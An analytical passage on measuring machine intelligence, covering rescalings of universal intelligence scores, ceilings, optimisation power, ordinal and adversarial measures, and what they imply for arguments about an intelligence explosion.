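In his original paper, Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. His formal definition is looser. A number measures a capacity if it is higher for whichever system has more of that capacity, and he mentions only in parentheses that one might also want the degrees to correspond. Any monotone rescaling of a measure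 therefore satisfies the definition. But the argument he builds on it uses ratios, because it requires a gain in a capacity to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design successors with that capacity.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total increase approaches a limit of about 21%, however many generations follow. But the gap to that limit shrinks by almost half with each generation, so the reciprocal of the gap nearly doubles. If that reciprocal is used as the measure of intelligence, then intelligence grows almost exponentially even in this example.

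### Why order alone fixes no growth rate

These cases follow from a general fact. If the score rises continuously over some period, a suitable monotone rescaling can turn its path into any other continuous rising curve over the same period.

To prove this, let s(t) be the path's score at time t and let g(t) be the target curve. Because the score always rises, the path reaches each score x only once, at a time T(x). Give x the new number f(x) = g(T(x)), which is the value of the target curve when the path reaches x. The path reaches higher scores later, and the target curve is higher at later times, so f keeps the scores in order. The path reaches the score s(t) at time t, so the new number for that score is g(t).

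On the path whose gap halves every year, choosing 2^t as the target produces the scale 1/(1−I), and choosing t produces its logarithm. The proof also works in reverse. If a quantity x starts at 1 and doubles every year, then 1 − 1/x levels off below one exactly as the raw score does in the table.

Progress need not be continuous. If machines come in separate generations, the rescaling can give each generation the next number on a chosen list. The original score can jump too. Leike and Hutter construct weights for which no deterministic agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999. Almost all the weight is on an environment where the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. An agent could multiply its score almost a thousandfold by changing only that action.

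The one restriction is that the rescaled score must not reach infinity while higher raw scores are still possible. If we want the halving path to grow hyperbolically and reach infinity in year 10, we might choose the target 1/(1−t/10). But the raw score in year 10 is only 0.999. Other agents can score higher, as does the path itself in year 11, and no finite rescaled scores are left for them.

A rescaled path can therefore grow without limit only if no agent with a finite number ranks above the whole path. Suppose a line of machines in the toy example levels off at 0.70. The strong agent, at 0.825, has a finite number on any ordinary scale, and the machines can never pass it. Likewise, if AIXI gets a finite number, no agent can have a higher one, so the rescaled score still has a ceiling. To remove the ceiling, the scale must leave AIXI out or give it an infinite score. This loses little,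 because no program can match AIXI's score, and for every agent a computer could run, there is a better one that a computer could also run.

The order of agents determines which of two machines is ahead, when one line of machines overtakes another, and whether a line has stalled below a better agent, but it does not determine any growth rate.

The choice of scale is also limited because the same rescaling applies to all agents, so a scale chosen to make one history look exponential also determines how every other history looks. Suppose one laboratory halves its gap to a perfect score, 1−I, every year, while another has a gap of 1/(1+t) after t years. On the scale 1/(1−I), the first laboratory reaches 1,024 after ten years and the second reaches 11. We could instead choose a scale on which the second laboratory's score doubles every year, but the first laboratory's score after ten years would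 then be 2^1,023, a number with 308 digits.

### A ceiling below one

Hutter's formula removes the ceiling in chess because he gave perfect play a score of exactly 1. Applied directly to Υ, the formula still leaves a ceiling, because every score is below 1 by at least the weight of hell, the environment that never gives any reward. If the shortest program for hell has n bits, that weight is 2^−n, so 1/(1−Υ) cannot exceed 2^n and −log₂(1−Υ) cannot exceed n. In the toy example n is 3, so 1/(1−Υ) is at most 8.

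The formula has to use the gap to the real ceiling. Each rescaled score in the table is 0.75, the distance from floor to ceiling in the toy example, divided by the agent's gap to that ceiling, so the worst possible agent gets 1.

| Agent | Υ | 1/(1−Υ) | Gap to the ceiling | 0.75/gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible | 0.125 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Random | 0.40 | 1.67 | 0.475 | 1.58 |
| Learner | 0.60 | 2.50 | 0.275 | 2.73 |
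| Strong | 0.825 | 5.71 | 0.05 | 15 |
| Best possible | 0.875 | 8 | 0 | infinite |

The learner could not double its score on Υ even once, but on the corrected scale its successors can double the score any number of times. The strong agent already scores 5.5 times as much as the learner on that scale.

The real ceiling is AIXI's score, which no program can compute exactly, but we can find bounds on it. It is at least as high as the score of any known agent, and at most one minus the weight of any environments known to give no reward. But for the best agent we know of, the lower bound is just its own score, so the ceiling might be only slightly higher, in which case the agent's rescaled score would be enormous.

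When scores are close to the ceiling, a small error in the estimated ceiling makes a large difference to 1/gap. Suppose the strong agent's successors halve their gap every year, and three forecasters plot 1/gap. One uses the correct ceiling of 0.875, one uses an estimate 0.005 too high, and one uses an estimate 0.005 too low.

| Year | Υ | 1/gap with ceiling 0.875 | With ceiling 0.880 | With ceiling 0.870 |
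|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8250 | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.8500 | 40 | 33 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.8625 | 80 | 57 | 133 |
| 3 | 0.8688 | 160 | 89 | 800 |
| 4 | 0.8719 | 320 | 123 | Υ is above the estimate |
| 5 | 0.8734 | 640 | 152 | Υ is above the estimate |

With the correct ceiling, the forecaster finds that the rescaled score doubles every year. If the estimated ceiling is too high, growth appears to slow down, and the rescaled score can never pass 200. If the estimate is too low, growth appears to speed up, and the rescaled score reaches infinity after about 3.3 years. An error of about half a percent in the ceiling is enough to produce either result. The forecaster with the low estimate will discover the mistake when a machine scores above 0.870, but no machine can score above the high estimate and reveal that error in the same way.

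Errors in the scores cause a similar problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes Υ as only asymptotically computable, which means that a computer can produce better and better approximations, but no one can say how close they are. An error of 0.01 changes the learner's rescaled score by about 4%. For an agent 0.011 below the ceiling, the true value of 1/gap is about 91, but the same error could make it appear to be anywhere from 48 to 1,000.

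Rescaling also does little to reveal gains in environments with tiny weights. Mastering a single 100-bit environment would raise the strong agent's rescaled score by less than two parts in 10²⁹. The gain would be noticeable only for an agent already within about 10⁻³⁰ of the ceiling. A rescaled score could therefore distinguish between the members of Hutter's society of near-perfect agents, but it would not noticeably change when a machine of roughly human ability learned to design much better computer chips, if chip design were one such environment.

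### A score with zero in the middle

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proposes a version of Υ in which environments can punish as well as reward. Every agent has a mirror image, which treats rewards as punishments and vice versa. If an agent scores x, its mirror image should score −x. The paper proves that this holds whenever the reference machine is symmetric, meaning that swapping rewards and punishments in an environment does not change how simple that environment is. An agent that ignores rewards is its own mirror image, so it must score zero.

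This score still has a ceiling. The proof that the sum converges compares it with Chaitin's constant, the probability that a prefix machine halts when coin tosses supply the bits of its program. That probability is below one, so scores lie between −1 and 1. Yet moving the zero changes how many doublings are possible. For the original score, Leike and Hutter mention a related choice, a symmetric weighting under which an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. Suppose we subtract 1/2 from every score and multiply the result by two, so that the random agent gets zero. An agent with an original score of 0.501 could not double that score, but its new score is 0.002, which can double almost nine times before it reaches 1.

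Symmetry also rules out some ways of removing the ceiling. Taking the reciprocal of the gap to the ceiling stretches the top of the scale and squeezes the bottom, so an agent and its mirror image no longer have opposite scores. A symmetric alternative is the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's height above the floor and its gap to the ceiling. This puts AIXI at plus infinity, its reward-minimising twin at minus infinity, and the midpoint of the original scale at zero. This rescaling is only an illustration, and symmetry does not require it. The cube of that logarithm is also symmetric but gives different growth rates.

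The paper has a weaker requirement for measures that only rank agents, such as the comparisons in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. If one agent ranks above another, its mirror image must rank below the other's. This requirement concerns only the order of agents, so it gives no basis for choosing between rescalings.

### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a measure that also uses the logarithm of a bounded fraction, though he did not design it to rescale Υ. It measures how small a target a process hits in the space of all possible outcomes, such as a chess program looking for a win or an engineer looking for a design.

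The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a measure of how large a set of outcomes is. For a finite list, the measure can be the number of outcomes in the set. Dividing the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the total number gives a fraction, and the optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the power is 2 bits. A process with 10 bits achieves an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities, and one with 20 bits achieves one in the best 1/1,048,576.

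If I is the share of outcomes worse than the one achieved, then 1 − I is the share at least as good, and both lie between zero and one. The power is −log₂(1 − I), the same formula as in the chess table. Power has no general upper limit, because 1 − I can be arbitrarily small if there are enough outcomes. A particular task may still have a limit, such as 3 bits for a task with eight outcomes.

Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the fractions are usually tiny. Someone rearranging the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. But the logarithm makes doubling hard to interpret. Doubling from 10 to 20 bits makes the fraction about a thousand times smaller, while doubling from 20 to 40 bits makes it about a million times smaller. If a process gains one bit a year, its score in bits grows linearly, while the reciprocal of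 the fraction doubles every year.

The choice of scale matters for an argument against an intelligence explosion that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes but does not endorse. The argument is that most search spaces are exponentially large, so exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains in performance. Even blind search fits this description. If a program tries 1,023 outcomes at random and keeps the best, the result will on average be at the edge of the best 1/1,024. Doubling the number of attempts roughly halves that fraction, which adds about one bit. Returns measured in bits therefore look terrible, because each further bit takes about as many attempts as all the previous ones together. But if performance is measured by the reciprocal of the fraction, it grows almost exactly in proportion to computing power.

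Whether poor returns lead to a fizzle depends on what the gains are worth when a machine reinvests them. In Yudkowsky's version, an amount of work w yields log(w), reinvesting this yields log(w + log(w)), and the series converges very quickly. With w = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms, the first yield is 9.97, the next is 9.98, and later yields hardly change. Adding log(w) to w assumes that one unit of improved performance is worth one unit of work. If each extra bit instead doubled the amount of work the machine could do, the same logarithmic returns would produce an explosion. Which assumption is closer to the truth is an empirical question that choosing a logarithmic scale does not answer.

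The number of bits also depends on the measure of outcomes. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the definition is not fully rigorous, because it is unclear what "a million random tries" means. A play is much more likely to result from drawing random words than random letters, so it would count for fewer bits if one drew words. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent did nothing or took some default action. If the best of eight outcomes would have happened half the time anyway, achieving it counts for 1 bit instead of 3.

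A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post rightly complained that the measure depends more on the size of the problem than on anything else. An agent that correctly sets 20 two-way switches, where only one combination is best, achieves 20 bits. If it does the same with 40 switches, it achieves 40 bits, although it may need no more skill. The measure also doesn't depend on how important the outcome is. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes only one bit.

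*Measuring Optimization Power* also extends the idea from outcomes to plans, by measuring how improbably good a plan is compared with all possible plans. An agent is in effect a plan for every situation, so one could try the same with Υ. For example, we could generate agents by tossing a coin for each bit of their programs, find the fraction that score at least as high on Υ as a given agent, and take the logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal. This rescaling uses only the order of scores, so we would not need to know the ceiling. It has no limit among computable agents, since the fraction goes to zero as scores approach the ceiling. But it is no easier to calculate, because we would have to compare an agent with every possible program.

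On this scale, an agent whose program is n bits long can never score more than n, because the coin tosses produce that program with probability 2^(−n). Suppose a self-improving program uses no randomness and receives nothing from outside. The original program and the number t fully determine its state after t steps, and specifying t takes only about log₂(t) bits. Its score therefore cannot grow exponentially, however capable the program becomes, because it can rise only about as fast as the logarithm of the running time, or roughly one bit each time the running time doubles.

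Yudkowsky discusses a similar result for a definition of self-improvement that he attributes to Mahoney (2010), which requires an isolated system to increase its Kolmogorov complexity. He accepts that this complexity can grow only as the logarithm of time, but he thinks a machine plainly doesn't need to increase it to have a large effect on the real world. The same reply applies to the coin-toss scale, and real machines also learn from data that their original programs did not contain. Yudkowsky devised his own definition for other work on machine intelligence, and he warns that it might not suit questions about an explosion, because the narrowness of a target corresponds only loosely to most of what we can observe in history. For those questions, he suggests reasoning about growth in more directly observable quantities.

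## Measures of intelligence that have no ceiling

Rescaling Υ preserves its ranking of agents. A more radical response is to replace the score. Υ has a ceiling because Legg and Hutter capped the reward in each environment and gave the environments a finite total weight, and neither choice follows from the idea of intelligence itself. Several researchers have built measures of intelligence from tasks that get harder without end, much as we measure high jumpers by the height of the bar rather than by their success rate, which can't exceed 100%. But height is measured in centimetres, so we know what jumping twice as high means, while the difficulty of the tasks may have no such unit.

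### Hibbard's hierarchy of opponents

Hibbard's 2011 measure uses a guessing game that Hibbard introduced in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008). Two programs, a predictor and an evader, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time and then see the other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and otherwise the evader wins. The predictor "learns" the evader if it wins every round from some point on, no matter how many it loses before that.

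No predictor can learn every evader, because an evader can run a copy of the predictor, work out its next prediction and do the opposite. But this evader must compute at least as much as the predictor. Hibbard proved that for any computable limit on running time, some predictor learns every evader that stays within the limit, and some evader escapes every predictor that stays within it. He therefore described the game as an arms race in computing resources.

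The winning predictor searches by brute force through a list of all programs. In round n, it runs each of the first n programs for as long as the limit allows, discards any whose output doesn't match the evader's choices so far, and predicts the next choice output by the first remaining program. Each wrong program can cause at most one mistake, because that mistake rules it out. Only finitely many programs come before the evader's own program on the list, so the mistakes eventually stop.

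Alexander and Hibbard (2021) correct the definition of the score in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*. The new definition starts from a fixed list of the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before the loop starts. Level m of the hierarchy contains every evader whose running time eventually stays below the largest value that any of the first m functions has taken so far. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader. The brute-force predictor can be adapted to any level, so there is no highest finite score.

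Some predictors learn the evaders at every level of the hierarchy, so their score is infinite. The Ackermann function, for example, is computable but eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, so a brute-force predictor that uses it as the time limit learns every evader in the hierarchy. All these predictors get the same infinite score, even if one learns many more evaders outside the hierarchy than another. Υ distinguishes better among the most capable programs, since for every program there is another with a higher Υ.

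What it means to double a finite score depends on the list of functions. Suppose that one predictor learns every evader whose running time in round n stays below n², but not every evader below n³, while a second predictor learns every evader that stays below 2ⁿ. If the list begins n, n², n³, 2ⁿ, the predictors score 2 and 4. If it begins n, 2ⁿ, n², n³, they score 1 and 4 (assuming that the fifth function grows faster than all of these). The same two predictors therefore differ in intelligence by a factor of two on one list and four on the other. Alexander and Hibbard concede that we can infer little from a one-point higher score about how much more complex the opponents are.

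Most levels of the hierarchy also distinguish predictors by opponents that could never run in the physical universe. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. An evader that took 2ⁿ steps in round n would need more than that for each round after the 400th. No finite number of rounds can establish a score either, because early losses don't count and a predictor that has lost a trillion rounds might win all the others.

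No program can decide in general which of two predictors has the higher score. Suppose one predictor always answers 1, and another answers 1 until some other program halts, then switches to a good strategy. The second predictor scores higher only if that program halts, and no program can decide in general whether another program halts.

To apply the measure to a general AI, Alexander and Hibbard imagine ordering the AI to play the guessing game as a predictor and then cutting off all its other input. They accept that the result would only approximate its intelligence, since it might be good at prediction and bad at everything else. They say one could also use the AI's chess rating, but they find the guessing game more interesting because skill at it has no upper bound.

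### Growth rates and infinite numbers

Hibbard's list is one way to measure how fast a function grows. Alexander and Hibbard show that ranking evaders by how fast their running times grow, using any other such method, also yields a measure of intelligence, or at least a classification of predictors.

They also prove that ordinary real numbers cannot do the whole job. Suppose that every function gets a real number, that a function which eventually overtakes another gets a higher one, and that the numbers have no upper limit. Then we can choose functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on that score above 1, 2, 3 and so on, and build a function that at each n exceeds all of f₁ to fₙ. This function eventually overtakes every function in the series, so its number would have to be greater than every whole number, and no real number is. (The theorem covers all functions, including many that no program's running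 time could follow. For actual running times a suitable scale of real numbers does exist, but no program could list an example for each whole number on it.)

One alternative is to measure intelligence with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past the finite ones. After the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. We can think of an ordinal as the length of a queue. The product α·β is then the length of β copies of a queue of length α, one behind another. So 2·ω is an endless series of pairs. If we number the people in it, we get 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in a single endless queue, so 2·ω = ω. But ω·2 is one endless queue behind another. The person at the front of the second queue has infinitely many people ahead, which is true of nobody in the first, so ω·2 is greater than ω.

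Doubling ω therefore either changes nothing or gives a higher ordinal, depending on the order of multiplication. Even if we choose the order that gives a higher ordinal, we don't get an ordinary growth rate. Growth of 10% is undefined, because no ordinal is 1.1 times ω. An agent that started at 1 and doubled every year would never reach ω, and one that went from ω to ω·2, ω·4 and ω·8 would never reach ω². Differences don't measure growth either, because one must add ω to reach ω whether one starts at 5 or five million.

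Ordinals can still label levels of difficulty. Alexander and Hibbard do this with two standard series of functions. In the slow-growing series, each level adds 1 to the function before it. In the fast-growing series, each level applies the previous function n times to an input n. In both series, the function at level ω has the same value at n as the function at level n.

| Level | Slow-growing series | Fast-growing series |
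|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2n |
| 2 | 2 | n × 2ⁿ |
| ω | n | outgrows every primitive recursive function |
| ω·2 | 2n | faster still |
| ω² | n² | faster still |

In the slow series, going from ω to ω·2 doubles the time an evader may take. In the fast series, going from 1 to 2 raises the limit in round 20 from 40 steps to about 21 million. Alexander and Hibbard say an advantage of these measures is that the size of a difference in score reflects the size of the difference in intelligence. That may hold within one series, but the two series give different sizes. Both extend far beyond the finite numbers, and neither provides a reason to prefer its steps to the other's.

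A predictor may need no more ability to learn evaders that are allowed twice the running time. By the linear speed-up theorem, one can usually redesign a Turing machine (the theoretical computer on which these measures count steps) to do the same job in a quarter of the steps, by letting each step handle more symbols. So for every evader that runs in under 2n² steps, another behaves identically and runs in under n². A predictor that learns every evader below n² therefore also learns every evader below 2n².

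Another of the proposed measures ignores constant factors. Computer scientists write O(n²) for the class of functions that eventually stay below some constant multiple of n², and a predictor has intelligence O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time is in that class. Doubling the running time leaves the class unchanged, and because the class is not a number, a score on this measure cannot double.

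The hyperreal numbers restore ordinary arithmetic. This system includes infinitely large numbers and treats each function as a number, so 2n is exactly twice n. Doubling is then well defined, but it applies to the opponents' running time. The logarithm of that time would be an equally valid measure, and on that scale going from n² to n⁴ is a doubling. The system also depends on a free ultrafilter, which determines which of two functions is greater when each is ahead infinitely often. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that no one can exhibit one.

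### Agents that only state what they know

Samuel Alexander, who objected in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* to the dominance of simple environments in Υ, has also proposed a measure without opponents or rewards. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) considers an agent that only lists what it knows, forever. Everything it knows is true, it knows whatever follows logically from what it knows, and some program could produce the same list. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a code.

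The codes are programs that print other programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. One that prints that program stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. A short loop that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on therefore stands for ω. If the loop starts from the program for ω, it stands for ω·2, and a further loop around these loops gives ω². To find each of these shortcuts, the writer must notice a pattern and generalise it. Alexander conjectures that each new technique that goes beyond all earlier ones takes strictly more intelligence than the last.

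On this scale, changing one line of a program doubles an agent's level from ω to ω·2, and the next shortcut, to ω², raises it more than any finite number of doublings would. There is no highest level that an agent of this kind can reach, but the scale does have an upper bound, the first ordinal that no program represents. Agents can keep rising toward this bound without reaching it, much as programs can approach AIXI's score.

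To argue for ordinals over real numbers, Alexander imagines a master agent that designs an endless series of sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If "significantly" means by at least one point, real numbers can't represent this, because the sub-agents would eventually pass any finite score given to the master. But if the steps can shrink, even a scale with a ceiling can represent it, with sub-agents at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on and the master at 1. The example therefore counts against real numbers only if equally significant improvements must be equal steps on the scale, and on Υ they need not be.

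His main theorem is that if agent A knows the code of agent B, and knows that everything B believes is true, A has the higher level. The proof is that A can use B's code to write a program that prints every ordinal code B knows. Since A knows that B's beliefs are true, A knows that all these codes are genuine. By the rule above, the new program is itself a code for an ordinal greater than all of B's. For example, if B knows codes for all the finite numbers and nothing higher, B's level is ω. A now knows a code for ω, so A's level is at least ω+1.

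Alexander applies this to machines that design machines. A designer presumably knows the code of what it builds. If it wants its successor to be intelligent, it will make sure the successor believes no mathematical falsehoods. The theorem then implies that the designer is more intelligent than its successor, so not even the first step of an intelligence explosion could happen. For readers who reject the measure, he adds a result that doesn't use it. There can be no infinite chain of agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that the next one is truthful, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

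This argument against an explosion doesn't require a ceiling on intelligence, but it depends heavily on the idealisation that agents have unlimited time. A successor that proves in a second what its designer would prove in a billion years doesn't count as more intelligent for it. A person can know the complete code of a chess program, and know that it never makes an illegal move, and still lose every game to it. The second result is also weaker than it looks, because a descending series must stop but can have any finite length. A designer at level ω could build a successor at level one million, which leaves room for a million more generations.

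The premise that designers know their successors to be truthful is also doubtful. A designer might test a machine thoroughly and have good reason to trust it without being able to prove that it never errs. Alexander considers a different objection, that a successor can learn from the world after it is built. He replies that at any moment it will have made only finitely many observations, which we could pass on to the designer. But then the theorem compares the successor with a better-informed designer, and doesn't show that the successor falls short of the designer as it was when it built the successor.

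Alexander allows one exception to his argument. Two machines could each write part of a third and keep their part secret, so that neither knew the whole code. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is neither ruled out nor inevitable. Testing any of this on a real machine would require ordering it to list true statements forever, disconnecting it from all input, and ignoring it if it misbehaved.

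### A test that gets harder as the agent succeeds

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes a more practical test that is also closer to Υ. It is meant to work for any agent, however intelligent or fast, and to let an examiner stop at any time. Like Υ, the test uses environments and rewards, but it starts with simple environments and moves on to more complex ones as the agent succeeds, much as some computerised exams choose harder questions after correct answers.

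Several changes make this feasible. A computer can calculate the complexity of an environment, defined as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a fixed number of interactions. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0. The agent's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards, which excludes environments like heaven and hell.

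The first environment has complexity level 1 and lasts a microsecond. Each environment lasts one and a half times as long as the one before. If the agent's average reward in an environment is R, the test multiplies the complexity level by 1 + R/2, so full reward raises it by half and zero reward leaves it unchanged. The final score is the average of R over all the environments.

That average cannot exceed 1, so this score has a ceiling, and an agent that scores 0.6 can't double its score. A score of zero at least has a clear meaning, since it is what a random agent gets. But a more successful agent faces harder environments, so the ratio of two agents' scores compares averages over different environments.

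Speed affects the ratio too. Suppose the test stops after 52 environments, which takes about 48 minutes. The first 35 last less than a second each. A person who can't act that quickly gets 0 in those. If she earns 0.5 in each of the other 17, her score is about 0.16. A machine that chooses no better but acts fast enough to earn 0.5 in every environment scores 0.5, about three times as much. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a version that counts interactions instead of seconds, which removes this effect.

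A longer test creates a further problem, because the average of an agent that earns nothing beyond a certain complexity will fall toward zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect intelligent agents to keep earning something, because complex environments contain many simple patterns, but they leave part of that argument to be confirmed. The results they give for humans and other types of agent are expected, not measured. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later developed the approach into a version called Lambda One in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (2012).

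Unlike the score, the complexity level has no upper limit, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe decline to use it as a measure of intelligence because the test moves an agent to the next level once it has used up all the environments at the current one, regardless of its results. They expect even a random agent to reach an infinite level if given unlimited time.

In a shorter test, the level can grow exponentially, but only because the test multiplies it by 1 + R/2 after each environment, where R is the agent's reward. An agent that earned 0.5 in every environment would raise its level by 25% each time and double it about every three environments. If the test added R/2 to the level instead, the same rewards would produce linear growth.

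## Whether differences and ratios of the score measure amounts of intelligence

A test's level can grow exponentially because the examiner chose to multiply instead of add. Physicists also choose how to assign numbers to mass, but the sun is still many times heavier than the earth. Measurement theory explains why ratios of mass are meaningful, and the same reasoning can be applied to Υ.

### Statements that survive a change of scale

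In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959), the philosopher Patrick Suppes compares the statement that the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶ with the statement that it is at least ten times the earth's. No one can judge the first without knowing the unit, but the second is true in any unit. Suppes concludes that a numerical statement is meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible change of scale.

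Which rescalings are permissible depends on how we get the numbers. A balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and the masses of objects in the same pan add up. Two scales that both fit these facts can differ only in their unit, so ratios of mass, unlike ratios of Celsius temperatures, don't depend on which scale we use. Suppes gives intelligence and the hardness of minerals as examples of ordinal scales, on which any rescaling that preserves order is permissible.

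He shows what goes wrong when someone ignores this. Suppose a psychologist has a test whose scores only rank people, and guesses that the child with more points per year of age has the higher IQ. If a seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, the older child is ahead, with 0.58 points per year against 0.43. But because only the ranking matters, we may replace the 3 with a 6 and leave the 7 alone. The younger child is now ahead with 0.86, although neither child has changed.

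A better way of measuring a property can move it to a richer scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that the Mohs scale of hardness is based on which minerals scratch which others, but later methods measure hardness on a ratio scale. Υ might similarly allow intelligence to be measured on a richer scale.

### The premise of proportionate gains

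The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a scale on which ratios are meaningful. Its central premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his formal version, G is a positive number that measures a system's capacity, and G′ is the highest G among the systems it could create. If system a has a higher G than system b, then G′(a)/G′(b) must be at least G(a)/G(b).

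Suppose humans have a G of 100 and can build a machine with a G of at most 110, and this machine can build one with a G of at most 121. Each gain is 10%, so the premise holds for this pair. The table shows what happens if we change the scale.

| Scale | Humans | First machine | Second machine | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 110 | 121 | 10% | 10% |
| All numbers doubled | 200 | 220 | 242 | 10% | 10% |
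| 50 subtracted | 50 | 60 | 71 | 20% | 18.3% |
| 100 added | 200 | 210 | 221 | 5% | 5.2% |

Doubling the numbers affects neither the premise nor the 10% figure. Subtracting 50 from each number makes the premise false, because the second gain is then proportionally smaller than the first. Squaring the numbers turns both gains into 21%, so the premise stays true but the 10% figure changes. The premise therefore requires a fixed zero, and describing a gain as 10% requires a full ratio scale.

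Chalmers also has a version of the argument that needs only an interval scale. He first defines δ, the minimum improvement between generations, as a difference in intelligence, and only later suggests treating it as a ratio. If we measure gains by subtraction, the second gain in the table is larger than the first on every scale. But this version guarantees only that each generation adds at least a fixed amount, which is linear growth. Chalmers allows that a critic could deny that such steps ever add up to superintelligence. He blocks this objection by making δ a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, for example 100 times. Gains of 10% then reach that level in 49 generations. But the level that counts as superintelligence also depends on where the scale's zero is. On the scale with 50 subtracted, 100 times the human level is 5,000, which is 5,050 on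 the original scale instead of 10,000.

In his reply to commentators, Chalmers says that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he regrets that none of the commentators focused on it.

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion also rely on a scale. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware bring only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. These gains stay linear if we change the scale's unit or zero point, but other rescalings that preserve the order of the scores can make them nonlinear. The finding therefore counts against an explosion only if differences in performance are meaningful.

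### Tossing a coin between two agents

Differences in Υ are meaningful because Υ is an expected reward. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Quarel and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that randomly picks one of several agents at the start and acts as that agent from then on. They prove that its score is the average of those agents' scores, weighted by the probability of picking each one. In the toy example, an agent that uses a fair coin toss to pick between the random agent (0.40) and the strong agent (0.825) scores 0.6125.

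An agent here is only a rule for choosing actions from the history, so it has no private memory to store the result of the toss. In the proof by Alexander and colleagues, the combined agent instead calculates the probability of each result from its own past actions. Suppose one agent always presses button A, and another presses A or B at random. The combined agent first presses A with probability 3/4. If it presses B, it must be acting as the random presser, so it continues at random. If it presses A, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is acting as the A-presser from 1/2 to 2/3, so its next press is A with probability 5/6. Every sequence of presses then has the same probability as if a real coin toss had chosen between the two agents at the start. The combined agent's expected reward in each environment is therefore the average of the two agents' expected rewards, and its score, the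 weighted sum over all environments, is the average of their scores.

This lets us compare differences in score. The learner, at 0.60, scores the same as an agent with a 47% chance of acting as the strong agent and a 53% chance of acting as the random one. Those odds, 0.20 to 0.225, are also the ratio of the learner's lead over the random agent to the strong agent's lead over the learner. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the same method in the 1940s to measure how much people value things from the gambles they prefer.

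If averaging has to hold, Υ is an interval scale, meaning that any other scale that respects averaging can differ from it only in its unit and its zero. Such a scale can give the worst and best possible agents any two numbers, as long as the best agent's is higher. The learner is 63% of the way from the floor to the ceiling of Υ, so it scores the same as an agent with a 63% chance of acting as the best agent and otherwise acting as the worst. Averaging therefore puts the learner's new number 63% of the way from the worst agent's number to the best agent's, and the same reasoning works for every other agent.

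Nonlinear rescalings break the rule that an agent choosing between two others by a fair coin toss scores their average. For example, dividing 0.75 by the gap to the ceiling gives the random agent 1.58 and the strong agent 15, which average 8.3. The coin-tossing agent has a gap of 0.2625, so it gets only 2.86.

Setting the coin-tossing agent's rescaled score to 8.3 by definition doesn't fix the rescaling in general, because different lotteries can produce the same agent. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for entering the code 00 and 0 for any other two-digit binary code. An agent that enters both digits at random is equivalent to a fair draw among four agents, each with a fixed code, whose rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. It is also equivalent to a fair toss between an agent that enters 0 and then a random digit, with an expected reward of 0.5, and one that enters 1 and then a random digit,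 with an expected reward of 0. Both descriptions give an average of 0.25. Squaring the expected rewards before averaging gives 0.25 for the first description and 0.125 for the second, so the same agent would have two different scores.

Rescaling the score can't restore unlimited growth if the new scale must respect averaging. Such a scale can only multiply the score by a finite number and add another, so it still has a ceiling. Ratios of gaps stay the same, however. If an agent's gap to the ceiling halves every year, it halves on every permissible scale, and the reciprocal of the gap doubles. We would need a further argument to call this a doubling of intelligence.

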